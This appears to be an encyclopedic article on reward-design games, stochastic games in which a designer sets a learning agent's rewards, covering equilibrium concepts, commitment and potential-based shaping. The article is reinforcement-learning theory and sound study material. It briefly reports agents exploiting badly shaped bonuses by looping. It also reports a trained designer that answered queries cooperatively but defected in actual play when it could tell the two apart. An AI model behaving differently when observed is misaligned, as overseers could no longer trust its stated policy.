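# Reward-design games: stochastic games in which one player sets the rewards of a learning agent

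## The designer, the learner and the stochastic game between them

A reward-design game is a game over time in which one player, the designer, chooses the rewards that another player, the learner, learns from. The learner acts in an environment and adapts to the rewards it gets. The designer has its own objective and pursues it by adding rewards, offering payments or interrupting the learner. For example, a navigation app plays this kind of game when it pays drivers to try unfamiliar routes, and an engineer does when writing bonus rewards so that a robot learns to walk sooner.

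Reward-design games draw on the economics of incentives and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) called this theory "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". A reward-design game instead models the source of the rewards as a player, the designer.

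### One decision-maker

The standard model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. If a policy produces the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. The value V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

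Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The learner can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the learner where it was. Entering R pays 1 and finishes the task, nothing else pays, and γ is 0.9. For a learner in M that steps right,

V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M),

which gives V(M) = 0.8/0.82 = 0.9756. The same reasoning in L gives V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(M) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(L), or 0.8566. Stepping left from M and then heading right again has a Q-value of only 0.7924, so the best policy steps right everywhere.

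A discount factor can also be read as the probability of continuing, so a factor of 0.9 gives the same values as an undiscounted task that ends with probability 0.1 after every step.

### Two players

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is an MDP with several players, each with its own actions and rewards. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced it, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's two players move among finitely many positions. At each position both pick a number without seeing the other's pick, one pays the other an amount that depends on the two picks, and the game then stops or moves at random to another position. The chance of stopping is above zero at every step, so play ends with probability 1 and expected payoffs stay finite, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game*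 explains. Shapley proved that each position k has a value Φₖ, and that both players have optimal policies that look only at the current position. In *Stochastic Games* these values are the unique solution of

Φₖ = val(payment now + expected Φ of the next position),

where "val" stands for the value of a one-shot game with those entries as its payoffs. The corridor equation has the same shape, with a maximum over one player's actions where Shapley has "val".

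In Shapley's game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A designer and a learner rarely have completely opposed interests, so their games are usually general-sum, meaning that the two players' rewards need not sum to zero. Fink later proved that general-sum stochastic games also have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

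### The general model

At step t the environment is in state sₜ. The designer picks a signal bₜ by its policy ρ, the learner picks an action aₜ by its policy π, and the next state depends on sₜ and aₜ. In most models the signal has no direct effect on the next state, so the designer can move the environment only by moving the learner. The two players maximise

- learner: the expected sum of γᵗ × [r(sₜ, aₜ) + fₜ]
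- designer: the expected sum of γᵗ × [u(sₜ, aₜ) − cₜ]

Here r is the task reward, which the learner would get without a designer, and fₜ is the designed reward. The designer's benefit from what happens is u, and the cost of its signal is cₜ.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses monetary payments for these terms. The learner's action leads to a random outcome o, and the designer has promised a payment b(o) for each possible outcome. This payment is added to the learner's reward and subtracted from the designer's. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023), the two players' interests are more closely aligned. The designer receives the learner's whole reward, including the designed part, plus a bonus when the learner visits a rarely seen state, minus a fixed penalty each time the designer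 switches the designed reward on.

### When one policy stands still

An MDP is a stochastic game with one player. Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that if all the other players follow fixed policies that depend only on the state, the remaining player faces a problem equivalent to an MDP. He also proves that a finite discounted MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. So neither the designer nor the learner needs to randomise against an opponent whose policy is fixed in this way.

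Ivanov and colleagues write out both the learner's and the designer's MDPs for their model. In the learner's MDP, a state consists of the environment's state and the payments now on offer, and future offers follow ρ as part of the environment's dynamics. In the designer's MDP, the actions are the offers, and the transition probabilities and rewards account for the learner's responses.

Suppose that in the corridor, a designer gains 0.25 on every step that the learner begins in L. The designer can also give the learner extra reward for stepping left there, into the wall, which keeps it in L. Without extra reward, the learner heads right, and the designer's expected total is 0.25/0.82, about 0.30.

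If the designer follows a fixed policy of paying 0.1 every time, staying in L forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 to the learner. This is more than 0.8566, so the learner stays. The designer nets 0.15 a step, for a discounted total of 1.5.

Suppose the designer now chooses again while the learner's response remains fixed. With payments of 0.1 due from the next step on, the learner stays in L even when the current offer is zero, because staying is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and setting off is worth 0.8824. The best policy in the designer's MDP is therefore never to pay, which yields 2.5.

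That plan works only while the learner keeps responding to payments that no longer come. If the learner solves its MDP again with no future payments in it, it leaves L unless the current offer is at least 0.0857, the value it loses from one step of delay. The designer's best response is to offer exactly 0.0857 each time, for a total of 1.64. The process stops there because neither player gains by changing its policy, provided that the learner stays when it is indifferent. Each round was an ordinary MDP, but each solution changed the other player's MDP, so determining which pairs of policies can last requires an equilibrium concept.

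### Choosing the reward once

In an older problem, the designer moves only once, before the learner starts. Singh and colleagues modelled it on evolution, which fixes the rewards that an animal then learns from for life. Their definition uses a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, and a probability distribution over environments. Each reward function, in each sampled environment, produces a history of the agent adapting to that environment, and a fitness function scores the history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected score, and it need not resemble the fitness function. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis restated the task as choosing an agent's internal rewards to serve its designer's goals. The problem is now known by the title of Sorg (2011), *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

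Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, build on that definition for robots that get their instructions in words. Given an instruction I, an environment E and a learning algorithm L, the designer looks for

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I).

This means training a policy on each candidate reward R, using the score function S to rate how well that policy follows the instruction, and keeping the reward whose policy scores best. The problem is bilevel, because each candidate in the outer search needs an inner optimisation before it can be scored. Only the final policy is scored here, whereas fitness in the 2009 version covers the whole history, including mistakes made while learning, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores lower.

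The names for the two roles vary a good deal between papers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which studies what tasks a reward can express, calls the designer Alice and the learner Bob.

| Work | Designer | Learner | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | principal | agent | payments for outcomes |
| Mguni and colleagues | Shaper | Controller | extra rewards in chosen states |
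| Singh and colleagues | evolution, or a search | agent | a reward function for life |
| *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* | Alice | Bob | a reward function |
| Work on Stackelberg games | leader | follower | a policy announced first |
| Work on steering players to an equilibrium | mediator | no-regret learners | payments within a budget |

### Five choices that separate the models

The models differ in what the designer may change, what it observes, what its signals cost, who moves first, and whether the learner best-responds or is still learning. Results from one model often fail to hold in another because one of these assumptions differs.

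Depending on the game, the designer can change the learner's rewards or its behaviour. Added rewards can be negative, but the payments used by Ivanov and colleagues cannot. Their designer can decline to pay the learner but cannot fine it, a restriction economists call limited liability. An interruption stops the learner or replaces its action for a time, so the designer directly influences the environment's next state.

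A designer can reward only what it observes. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish an observed-action model, in which payments depend on the action, from a hidden-action model, in which they depend on the outcome. Suppose the corridor's designer sees only which cell the learner ends up in. A learner that tries to leave L and slips now also collects the payment, which makes trying to leave more attractive. The smallest constant payment that keeps the learner in L therefore rises from 0.0857 to 0.0878. The difference is small because slips are rare.

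How freely the designer intervenes depends on what it loses by doing so. In the contract model, the designer loses every unit of reward the learner receives. Mguni and colleagues subtract an amount from the designer's payoff when it switches the extra reward on, whatever the size of that reward, which gives it a reason to intervene only in a few useful states. In the optimal reward problem, the designer loses nothing by intervening. Ivanov and colleagues object that much of the work on reward shaping (adding rewards to speed up or redirect learning) overlooks the cost of interventions and assumes control over other parties' training that a designer seldom has. This objection is much stronger when the learner belongs to someone else than when an engineer is training her own robot.

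The order of moves differs even between similar models. The contract designer posts its offer, and the learner sees it before acting. In the game of Mguni and colleagues, both players see the state, the learner acts, and the designer then decides whether to add to the reward. Moving first within a step is a weaker commitment than fixing a policy for all later steps. The designer in the corridor moved first at every step but still had a reason to stop its payments of 0.1 once the learner was counting on them.

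The last choice, whether the learner has finished adapting, probably has the most effect on which theorems apply. Ivanov and colleagues analyse a learner that best-responds and breaks ties in the designer's favour, while Mguni and colleagues let both players learn at once. Garrido-Merchán points out that the reduction to an MDP is exact for a fixed opponent but fails while the opponent is still changing, because the rewards and transitions drift from one episode to the next. Q-learning then loses its guarantee of convergence. If the other player's behaviour depends on a finite internal memory, including that memory in the state recovers an MDP. But a designer can seldom observe a learner's memory, and without it the problem is only a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

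An agent that is still learning can also need a different reward from one that has finished learning. Singh and colleagues tested this in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that used Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. Many of these beat the best reward built from fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still led to low fitness. In the long run Q-learning finds the optimal policy for whatever reward it gets, so an agent with unlimited time should not need much help with thirst, but the penalty helped agents that had only one lifetime to learn.

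## Commitment, best responses and equilibrium

The designer in the corridor first planned to give a reward of 0.1 on every step, then wanted to give none, and settled on 0.0857. It could keep revising because nothing bound it to an earlier plan. Three equilibrium concepts are common in work on reward-design games, and they differ mainly in how far the designer can commit to a plan.

### Three equilibrium concepts

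In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the designer commits to a policy ρ for the whole game before the learner chooses. Let BR(ρ) be the set of the learner's best responses to ρ, and let V be the designer's value. The designer picks the ρ that achieves

max over ρ of [ max over π in BR(ρ) of V(ρ, π) ].

The inner maximum means that a learner with several best responses picks the one the designer likes most. Game theorists call this the strong version, and the weak version replaces the maximum with a minimum. Both versions assume that the designer will carry out its whole policy, including any part it comes to regret, and that the learner knows the policy before acting. Garrido-Merchán points out that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

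Subgame-perfect equilibrium does without the long-term promise, and each offer binds the designer for the current step only. A subgame is what remains of the game from some state onwards. As Ivanov and colleagues define the equilibrium, the learner best-responds to every possible offer in every state, and the designer makes the offer in each state that is best for itself from then on. The learner can therefore ignore any threat or promise that the designer would not want to keep when the time came.

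A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the designer's policy depends only on the current state, and the learner's only on the state and the current offer, so neither player can punish or reward what happened earlier. The policies at the end of the corridor example form such an equilibrium. In a game with a known last step, solving backwards from that step also produces one. When there is no last step, policies in a subgame-perfect equilibrium can depend on earlier play, which can greatly benefit the designer.

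### An empty threat in a two-step game

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a two-step game that has three states. Play starts in s₀, and the outcome there, L or R, decides whether the second step takes place in s_L or s_R. The learner has the same two actions in every state. One costs it 0.8 and produces L with probability 0.9, and the other is free and produces L with probability 0.1. Each L is worth 14/9 to the designer and each R nothing. The designer sees outcomes but not actions, cannot fine the learner, and does not discount.

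In a single step, if the designer pays b for L, the learner expects 0.9b − 0.8 from the costly action and 0.1b from the free one. These are equal at b = 1, where the learner expects 0.1. If the learner breaks the tie in the designer's favour, the designer expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5, compared with 0.1 × 14/9, or about 0.16, from paying nothing.

In the two-step game, a subgame-perfect designer pays 1 for L in both s_L and s_R, because that is optimal once either state is reached. The learner expects 0.1 in either state, so it is indifferent between them. The first step is then the same as the one-step problem, and the designer again pays 1. The designer's total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the learner's is 0.2.

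Now let the designer commit to paying nothing in s_R. The learner will take the free action there and get 0, while s_L is still worth 0.1 to it. Reaching s_L has become part of its pay, so a first payment of 0.9 is enough. The designer's total is

0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9 + 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 14/9) = 1.04 + 0.016 = 1.056.

The appendix by Ivanov and colleagues gives 1.04 because it sets the designer's value for s_R to zero. The remaining 0.016 arises because even the free action produces L with probability 0.1.

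The gain depends on a threat that the designer would rather not carry out. If the game reaches s_R, the designer would earn 0.5 by giving a reward of 1 but only 0.16 by refusing. If the learner expects the designer to give in, it values s_R as highly as s_L, and a reward of 0.9 is no longer enough to make it take the costly action in s₀. If the bluff fails this way, the designer gets 0.57, well below the 1.0 it could have had without bluffing.

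The threat also lowers the players' joint total from 1.2 to 1.156, and the designer gains only because the learner's share halves. One time in ten, the punishment falls on a learner that took the costly action but was unlucky. Ivanov and colleagues prefer subgame-perfect equilibrium partly because a learner that explores or makes mistakes will trigger punishments that hurt both sides.

Promises need commitment as much as threats do. The designer can also reach 1.056 by paying nothing in the first step, 2 for L in s_L, and still nothing in s_R. But once in s_L, the designer expects to lose 0.4 on that promise and would rather cut the payment to 1.

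### When commitment is worth having

In the corridor, the designer gains nothing from commitment. A designer that sees actions can pay the learner exactly what the learner gives up by obeying, so the learner ends with what it could have had alone. If the designer cannot impose fines, no threat can leave the learner with less. Ivanov and colleagues accordingly find that with observed actions their subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium. The three-state learner gets more than it could have had alone, because the designer can pay only for a noisy outcome, and commitment lets the designer take back some of this surplus.

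Commitment also does not change the value of a two-player zero-sum game. In other one-shot games, a leader that can commit to a random choice does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies that are best responses to each other) of the simultaneous-move game. Garrido-Merchán credits this result to von Stengel and Zamir.

Which player commits can determine who gains more. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, modified the video game Space Invaders so that one player received all the bullets and could sell them to the other. A hit earned the seller 0.1 and the buyer 1. When the seller was the leader, it learned to charge a high price and took most of the gains from trade. When the buyer was the leader, it learned to refuse high prices and took most of the gains itself.

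### Ties

The best payment in the one-step problem makes the learner exactly indifferent between the two actions. Suppose the costly action actually costs the learner 0.81. The learner now needs a payment of 0.81/0.8 = 1.0125 to choose it, so if the designer offers 1, the learner takes the free action. The designer's expected payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.056, while the learner's value is still 0.1. A learner's value changes smoothly with its rewards, but its action can switch when two actions are nearly equal in value, and the designer's payoff depends on the action.

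The cheap remedy is to pay slightly more than the minimum. Raising the payment to 1.02 costs the designer 0.018 more in expectation and still works if the agent's cost is as high as 0.816. Ivanov and colleagues call such extra payments nudging. Their upper bound on the loss with nudging grows with the errors in the estimated Q-values. The bound is also larger when different actions lead to similar outcomes, because paying for outcomes then gives the agent less reason to choose one action over another.

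Ties matter without payments too. Garrido-Merchán gives this one-shot game, with the designer's payoff first in each cell:

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Designer plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Designer plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is always better for the designer, so without commitment the designer plays up, the learner plays left, and the designer gets 2. If the designer commits to playing up with probability p below 1/2, the learner plays right and the designer gets 3 + p. At exactly 1/2 the learner is indifferent, and the designer gets 3.5 under strong tie-breaking but 1.5 if the learner plays left. Committing to p = 0.49 gives the designer 3.49 however the learner breaks ties.

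This pattern is typical of one-shot games with finitely many actions. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment unstable if the learner has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the best commitment is unique and is either deterministic and stable or random and unstable. So when the best commitment is random, the leader gets its optimal payoff only if the learner breaks a tie in the leader's favour.

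In almost all such games, a small shift away from the tie secures nearly the same payoff, which is the usual justification for assuming strong tie-breaking. However, a designer that can set rewards only in coarse increments may be unable to make a small enough shift. If the designer stays very close to the tie, a learner that best-responds only approximately may not choose the intended response.

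### Why commitment is hard to compute

Dynamic programming solves an MDP by working back from later states to earlier ones. In the three-state game, it finds that the best offer in s_R is 1, which gives the subgame-perfect total of 1.0. It does not find the commitment to withhold the reward in s_R, because the benefit of that commitment arises in s₀, before s_R is reached. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, prove that improving the designer's rule at a single step can produce a policy that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, even if the method uses both players' correct long-term values.

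Learning by trial and error has the same problem. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove this with a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round the designer gets 0 if both players cooperate. It loses 1 if only it defects, 2 if only the learner defects, and 3 if both do. The learner always gains 1 by defecting, and loses 2 whenever the designer defects. The designer's best policy is tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's last move. The learner responds by always cooperating, so the designer gets 0 a round.

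If the designer reacts to the learner's last move in any way other than tit-for-tat, the learner always defects. The designer therefore sees defections only while playing some other policy, when it gets −2 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. From those rounds, the designer learns through Q-learning to cooperate after a defection, and so abandons tit-for-tat. While it does play tit-for-tat, the learner never defects, so no experience corrects the mistake. The proof covers Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, at any learning rate, when the learner best-responds at once. Ivanov and colleagues note that the same procedure does find a subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with a last step.

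Gerstgrasser and Parkes' remedy is to include the learner's adaptation in the designer's training episodes. Each episode begins with questions about the designer's policy, such as what it does after a defection. The designer earns no reward for its answers, but the learner best-responds to them in the game that follows, so good answers lead to reward there. On repeated two-action games, this took about 50,000 steps of experience, compared with 1.28 billion for an earlier method with similar reported results.

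The designer must also act in real play the way it said it would when answering questions. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it one extra bit showing whether it was answering a question or playing the game, it learned to answer like a tit-for-tat player and then defect throughout the game.

Dibangoye and colleagues keep dynamic programming but redefine the state. Once the designer has fixed its policy for the first few steps, their method makes a record for each way the learner might have responded. Each record contains the probabilities of the possible histories and each player's expected total reward so far. These records form a credible set. The designer's next decision determines the next credible set, so the designer faces a deterministic MDP whose states are credible sets. The method chooses among the records only after the policy is complete, picking those with the highest total for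 the learner and, among those, the highest for the designer.

Applied to the three-state game, a first payment of 0.9 gives two records:

| Learner's first action | Learner so far | Designer so far | Chance of s_L | Learner's total | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.056 |
| Free | 0.09 | 0.066 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.256 |

The totals assume that the designer then pays 1 in s_L and nothing in s_R. After one step, the free action looks better for the learner, but a method that discarded the other record at that point would lose the best commitment. At the end, the learner's totals are equal, and the learner breaks the tie in the designer's favor.

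This exact method requires a lot of computation. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that even finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. They therefore work with a sample of credible sets and bound the resulting error. In a six-step centipede game, where players take turns either to grab the larger share of a growing pot or to let it grow, their method earned the leader 4.67, compared with 1 for backward induction. In three of their five test games, all the methods that finished reached the same value. In one of those three, played over six steps, the credible-set method took 209 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for backward induction.

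### Value iteration without a last step

In a game that never ends, dynamic programming usually means value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and updates them repeatedly. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that this converges when the players' interests are opposed, because each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by a factor of γ. Convergence is not guaranteed in general-sum games, and *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013) gives a counterexample in which value iteration cannot converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Jeong and Lee (2026) warn that leader-follower updates can also end in a cycle of policies. They give no example, but a small game with bonuses provides one.

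In the waiting state, the designer either keeps 1 or pays a bonus, which gives the learner 3 and moves the game to the working state. There, the learner either continues, which earns it 1 and the designer 3, or stops, which earns both players 0 and returns the game to waiting. The discount factor is 0.75. If the learner never stops, the designer should pay, since paying is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9 to it and never paying is worth 4. But if the designer always pays, the learner should stop and collect the bonus again, which is worth 5.14 to it, against 4 for continuing. If the learner always stops, the designer should not pay, and if the designer never pays, the learner should continue. Value iteration that starts from zero repeats this loop every five rounds, so it does not converge.

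What Jeong and Lee prove is a bound on the error in the Q-values after k rounds:

error ≤ 6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The number ε limits how much either player's Q-value can drop when the other player changes its action. The first term of the error bound goes to zero over time, but the second, which depends on ε, does not. In the paper's test, a game with one state and γ = 0.8, ε must be at least 0.5. This makes the second term at least 7.5, three times the leader's equilibrium value of 2.5. The measured error shrank steadily in that test, but the bound is too loose to explain why. The bound also assumes a deterministic equilibrium, which the bonus game does not have.

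In the only Markov perfect equilibrium of the bonus game, the designer pays with probability 2/3 and the learner continues with probability 7/12. The designer's value from the waiting state is 4, the same as if it never paid. If the designer can commit to paying with probability 2/3, the learner always continues under strong tie-breaking, and the designer's value rises to 8.44.

There is not always a best commitment among those that depend only on the state. Bucarey Lopez, Ordóñez and colleagues (2019) found games with no strong Stackelberg equilibrium in such commitments. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* distinguishes that equilibrium from the fixed point of value iteration and proves that the two coincide in some classes of games, including those where the learner cares only about its immediate reward.

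With memory, the designer in the bonus game can pay one bonus and refuse all later ones, which is worth 9 to it. It can also get 9 without commitment if both players plan to switch permanently to the random policies of the Markov perfect equilibrium should the learner ever stop. Stopping is then worth 4 to the learner, no more than continuing, so the learner has no incentive to stop, and neither player would regret carrying out the threat.

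## How the learner's value splits into task reward and designed reward

If a designer knows how much of the learner's value comes from task reward and how much from designed reward, it can at least partly predict the effect of an added reward.

### Values add for one policy at a time

For any one policy π, the expected discounted sum of r + f is the expected discounted sum of r plus that of f. Therefore

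V^π(total) = V^π(task) + V^π(designed),

and the Q-values of π add in the same way. A related split, into the current payment and the value of continuing, underlies the contract models.

Optimal values do not add like this. Suppose the corridor's designer again gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the learner steps left in L, and the learner starts in L.

| What the learner does in L | Task part | Designed part | Total |
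|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 0.8566 | 0 | 0.8566 |
| Steps left every time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each row, the task value and the designed value add up to the total value. The best task value and the best designed value sum to 1.8566, but no policy earns that much because the learner cannot both leave L and stay in it. The best total never exceeds the sum of the separate maxima, and it equals that sum only if one policy achieves both.

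The split also changes abruptly when the learner switches actions. If the payment rises from 0.08 to 0.09, the learner's optimal total value rises only from 0.857 to 0.9, but the part from task reward drops from 0.857 to zero.

### Potential-based shaping

To speed up learning without changing what is best for the learner, a designer can add a reward that is worth the same under every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

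f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over three steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum over T steps telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the game never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows.

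The designed part of the learner's value is then −Φ(s₀), whatever path the learner takes. This shifts every policy's value from s₀, and the Q-value of every action there, by the same amount, so the best actions remain the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats this kind of shaping as a gradient, whose sum along a path also depends only on the path's ends.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to R, so that Φ is −2 at L, −1 at M and 0 at R. Moving from L to M earns 1.1 in designed reward, and moving from M to R earns 1. A learner that stays in L earns 0.2 a step, which is worth 2 if it stays forever. Heading right is also worth exactly 2 in designed reward, slips included, so the designed reward favors neither choice. Adding the task reward gives totals of 2 for staying and 2.8566 for heading right, so the difference is still 0.8566.

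The learner also gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. Stepping from L to M and back earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, the same as standing still for two steps.

A bonus that ignores backward steps loses this protection. If the designer gives 0.5 for every step closer to R and subtracts nothing for steps away, going back and forth between L and M is worth 2.13, compared with 1.77 for finishing. Ng and colleagues traced several known failures to such rewards, including a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect its bonus for progress. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave a similar one-sided bonus to agents crossing a grid. Moving back and forth between two cells was worth about 2, while the reward for the goal was at most 1. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

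*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem's converse: among added rewards that depend on transitions, and apart from the usual rescaling of rewards, only the potential-based form preserves the optimal policies without further assumptions about the transitions or the task reward. A designer that knows the environment can also preserve them with other rewards. For example, the payment of 0.08 in the corridor is not potential-based, but it is too small to change the best policy.

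The result extends to stochastic games. Garrido-Merchán recounts Devlin and Kudenko's proof that the Nash equilibria stay the same when each player receives its own potential-based term, although the players may learn a different equilibrium than they would have without these terms. In Mguni and colleagues' game, the shaping reward that the designer learns to choose also has a telescoping form. The same cancellation can also enforce a fixed relation between two players' payoffs.

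### What has to be true at the end of an episode

If the game stops in a state with a non-zero potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on where and when the learner stopped. Suppose the designer gives R a potential of −1.2. By heading right from L, the learner then loses 0.771 × 1.2 = 0.925 in designed value, more than the 0.857 it gains in task value, so it is better off never finishing.

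The proof for endless games avoids this by treating a finished game as one that stays in its last state forever. The learner would then keep receiving a designed reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) at each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards, −Φ(s_T), cancels the leftover. Training normally stops at the terminal state, so the learner never receives them. The standard remedy, due to Grześ, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

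That remedy has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with short training episodes and a reward only for reaching a goal. If the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, although this may change the optimal policy.

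Designed reward can also draw a learner towards a bad ending early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose to zero at the goal, in a grid where stepping into lava also ended the episode and so had a potential of zero too. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 in designed reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the two endings give equal designed reward, so dying is never optimal. Yet a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled deaths early in training, before the agents had learned the value of a whole episode.

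An episode that reaches the time limit stops without entering a terminal state. In this experiment the limit was 324 steps and γ was 0.99, so the discounted potential left over from the last state was at most 0.04 times the largest potential.

### How shaping changes learning

Potential-based shaping affects how fast the learner finds an optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped Q-learner whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state. The proof assumes that the learner chooses actions based on the differences between their Q-values, and for such a learner, shaping serves as an initial guess about which states are good.

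The ideal guess for Φ is the optimal value, V*. With Φ = V* in the corridor, the expected one-step reward (task plus designed) is zero for stepping right, −0.183 for stepping left in M, and −0.086 for stepping into the wall in L. A learner that looked only one step ahead would therefore act optimally, though a designer that already knew V* would have little need for a learner.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two cruder guesses, a potential based on the shortest walkable path and one based on straight-line distance. Their agents saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of a 9 × 9 grid and learned with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, in ten runs per condition. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning with both patch sizes, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. On an easier task with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential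 and the smaller patch got stuck in loops and never learned.

One possible cause of the looping was the small reward for standing still, like the 0.2 in the corridor. Adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials can turn that reward into a penalty without changing the ranking of policies that finish. The agents still looped after this change, so the reward for standing still cannot be the only cause. In other settings, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen constant improved learning when the initial Q-values were badly matched to the rewards.

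### When the two discount factors differ

The cancellation also needs the discount factor in the shaping formula to equal the one in the learner's update rule, a condition that *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states explicitly. Suppose the designer uses g and the learner uses h. The designed reward can be rewritten as

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [hΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − h)Φ(s′).

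The bracket telescopes for this learner. With terminal potentials at zero, the designed part of its value is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (g − h) × expected sum of [Φ(s₁) + hΦ(s₂) + h²Φ(s₃) + …].

The second term depends on which states the learner visits, so it can change the best policy. In effect, the designer also adds a reward of (g − h)Φ(s′) for every state s′ the learner enters.

Suppose the corridor's learner discounts by 0.9, but the designer uses 0.85 in the formula and keeps the potentials at −2, −1 and 0. Staying in L now earns 0.3 a step, for a total of 3. Heading right earns 0.857 from the task, 2 from the starting potential and 0.084 from the leftover, for a total of 2.94, so the learner stays in L. A mismatch of just 0.05 changes the learner's choice because it adds reward on every step, and adds the most in the state farthest from the goal.

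If g is larger than h, negative potentials penalise delay, and positive potentials reward the learner for staying in high-potential states. In this case, adding the same constant to all non-terminal potentials can also change the best policy, because the constant affects the reward for each extra step.

Designers often leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which sets g = 1. This is correct only if the learner does not discount. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which refines rewards written by language models, notes that those rewards omit the correction and so have no guarantee about the optimal policy. They can also include per-step bonuses, which may encourage a learner to delay finishing. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which route the learner prefers.

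*TACO* (2026) deliberately sets g to 1 to train language models that use tools. Its potential is the score of the answer the model would give if it stopped at that point, so each step earns the change in that score. The training method then normalises rewards across groups of attempts, which breaks the exact cancellation. The paper therefore cites the theorem as a reason to choose this form of reward, not as a guarantee for the whole training process.

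### Discounting as the chance of continuing

Because a discount factor works like a chance of continuing, a risk of interruption makes the learner discount more. Suppose that after every step there is a chance q that an interruption ends the game for good, with no further reward. The learner receives the reward at step t only if it has escaped interruption t times, which has probability (1 − q)ᵗ. That reward's weight in the learner's value is

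gᵗ × (1 − q)ᵗ = [g(1 − q)]ᵗ,

so a learner with discount factor g behaves as if it had no interruptions and a discount factor of g(1 − q).

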